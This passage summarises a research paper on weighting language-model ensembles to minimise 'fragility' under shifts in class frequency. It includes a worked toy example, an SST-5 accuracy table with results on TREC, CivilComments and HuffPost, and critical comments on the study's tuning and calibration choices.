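holds for every possible set of class frequencies q. The method looks for the weights with the lowest fragility. It alternates between finding the class frequencies that are worst for the current weights and improving the weights for those frequencies.

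In an invented example, two classes are equally common and the target risk τ is 0.5. Ensemble A has risks of 0.2 and 0.6 on the two classes, and ensemble B has risks of 0.35 and 0.5. A has the lower average risk, 0.40 against 0.425. But B's risk can't exceed τ at any class frequencies, so its fragility is zero. A's fragility is about 0.16, and its worst case occurs when about 92% of the inputs belong to the harder class. The method would therefore select B, despite its higher risk at the original frequencies.

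The same trade-off appears in the results on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five classes, from very negative to very positive. Cetinkaya and colleagues found the class that the eight models classified least accurately on validation data, then replaced a growing share of the test set with examples from that class. The table gives accuracy for their method and two other ways of choosing the weights.

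| Share replaced by the hardest class | Lowest fragility | Group DRO | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| 31% | 44.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| 45% | 42.5 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 65% | 40.5 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| 100% | 36.3 | 32.5 | 28.3 |

Minimising fragility scores 8.0 points higher than minimising average loss when every example belongs to the hardest class, but 4.9 points lower when there is no shift. It starts to score higher when somewhere between 31% and 45% of examples have been replaced with ones from that class. This is an ID-OOD trade-off between two settings of the same ensemble, and the choice of target τ affects it. On SST-5, a higher τ raised accuracy under the most severe shift and lowered it without a shift.

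The method had the highest accuracy under shift on three other text data sets. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it reached 72.0% on the hardest class, compared with 69.9% for group DRO and 61.7% for a plain average. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, 2.0 points above the next best. On HuffPost, where the models classify headlines from later years than those used to fit the weights, its worst-year accuracy was 77.2%, only 0.2 points above the next best.

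The ensemble was often only slightly more accurate than the best single model. Running eight models instead of one raised overall accuracy only from 71.6% to 72.1% on CivilComments and from 78.2% to 78.8% on HuffPost. The gain was larger on TREC, where accuracy averaged over all levels of shift rose from 71.3% to 74.1%.

Cetinkaya and colleagues compute the target from the original data and fit the weights without shifted data. The target also depends on a constant that they set separately for each data set, from 0.19 on HuffPost to 0.80 on CivilComments. They describe these as the highest values the computation could handle. They kept the competing methods' settings fixed across data sets, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

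They also didn't calibrate the language models' probabilities, although they note that their method of extracting these probabilities makes the models overconfident. Each model's probabilities are computed by comparing the likelihoods it assigns to the possible answers, and these likelihoods can differ widely. Their proofs don't need calibrated probabilities, but the ensemble's accuracy may still depend on calibration. The baselines include a plain average, an average weighted by accuracy and a majority vote, but no average of calibrated models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain calibration alone could have provided.
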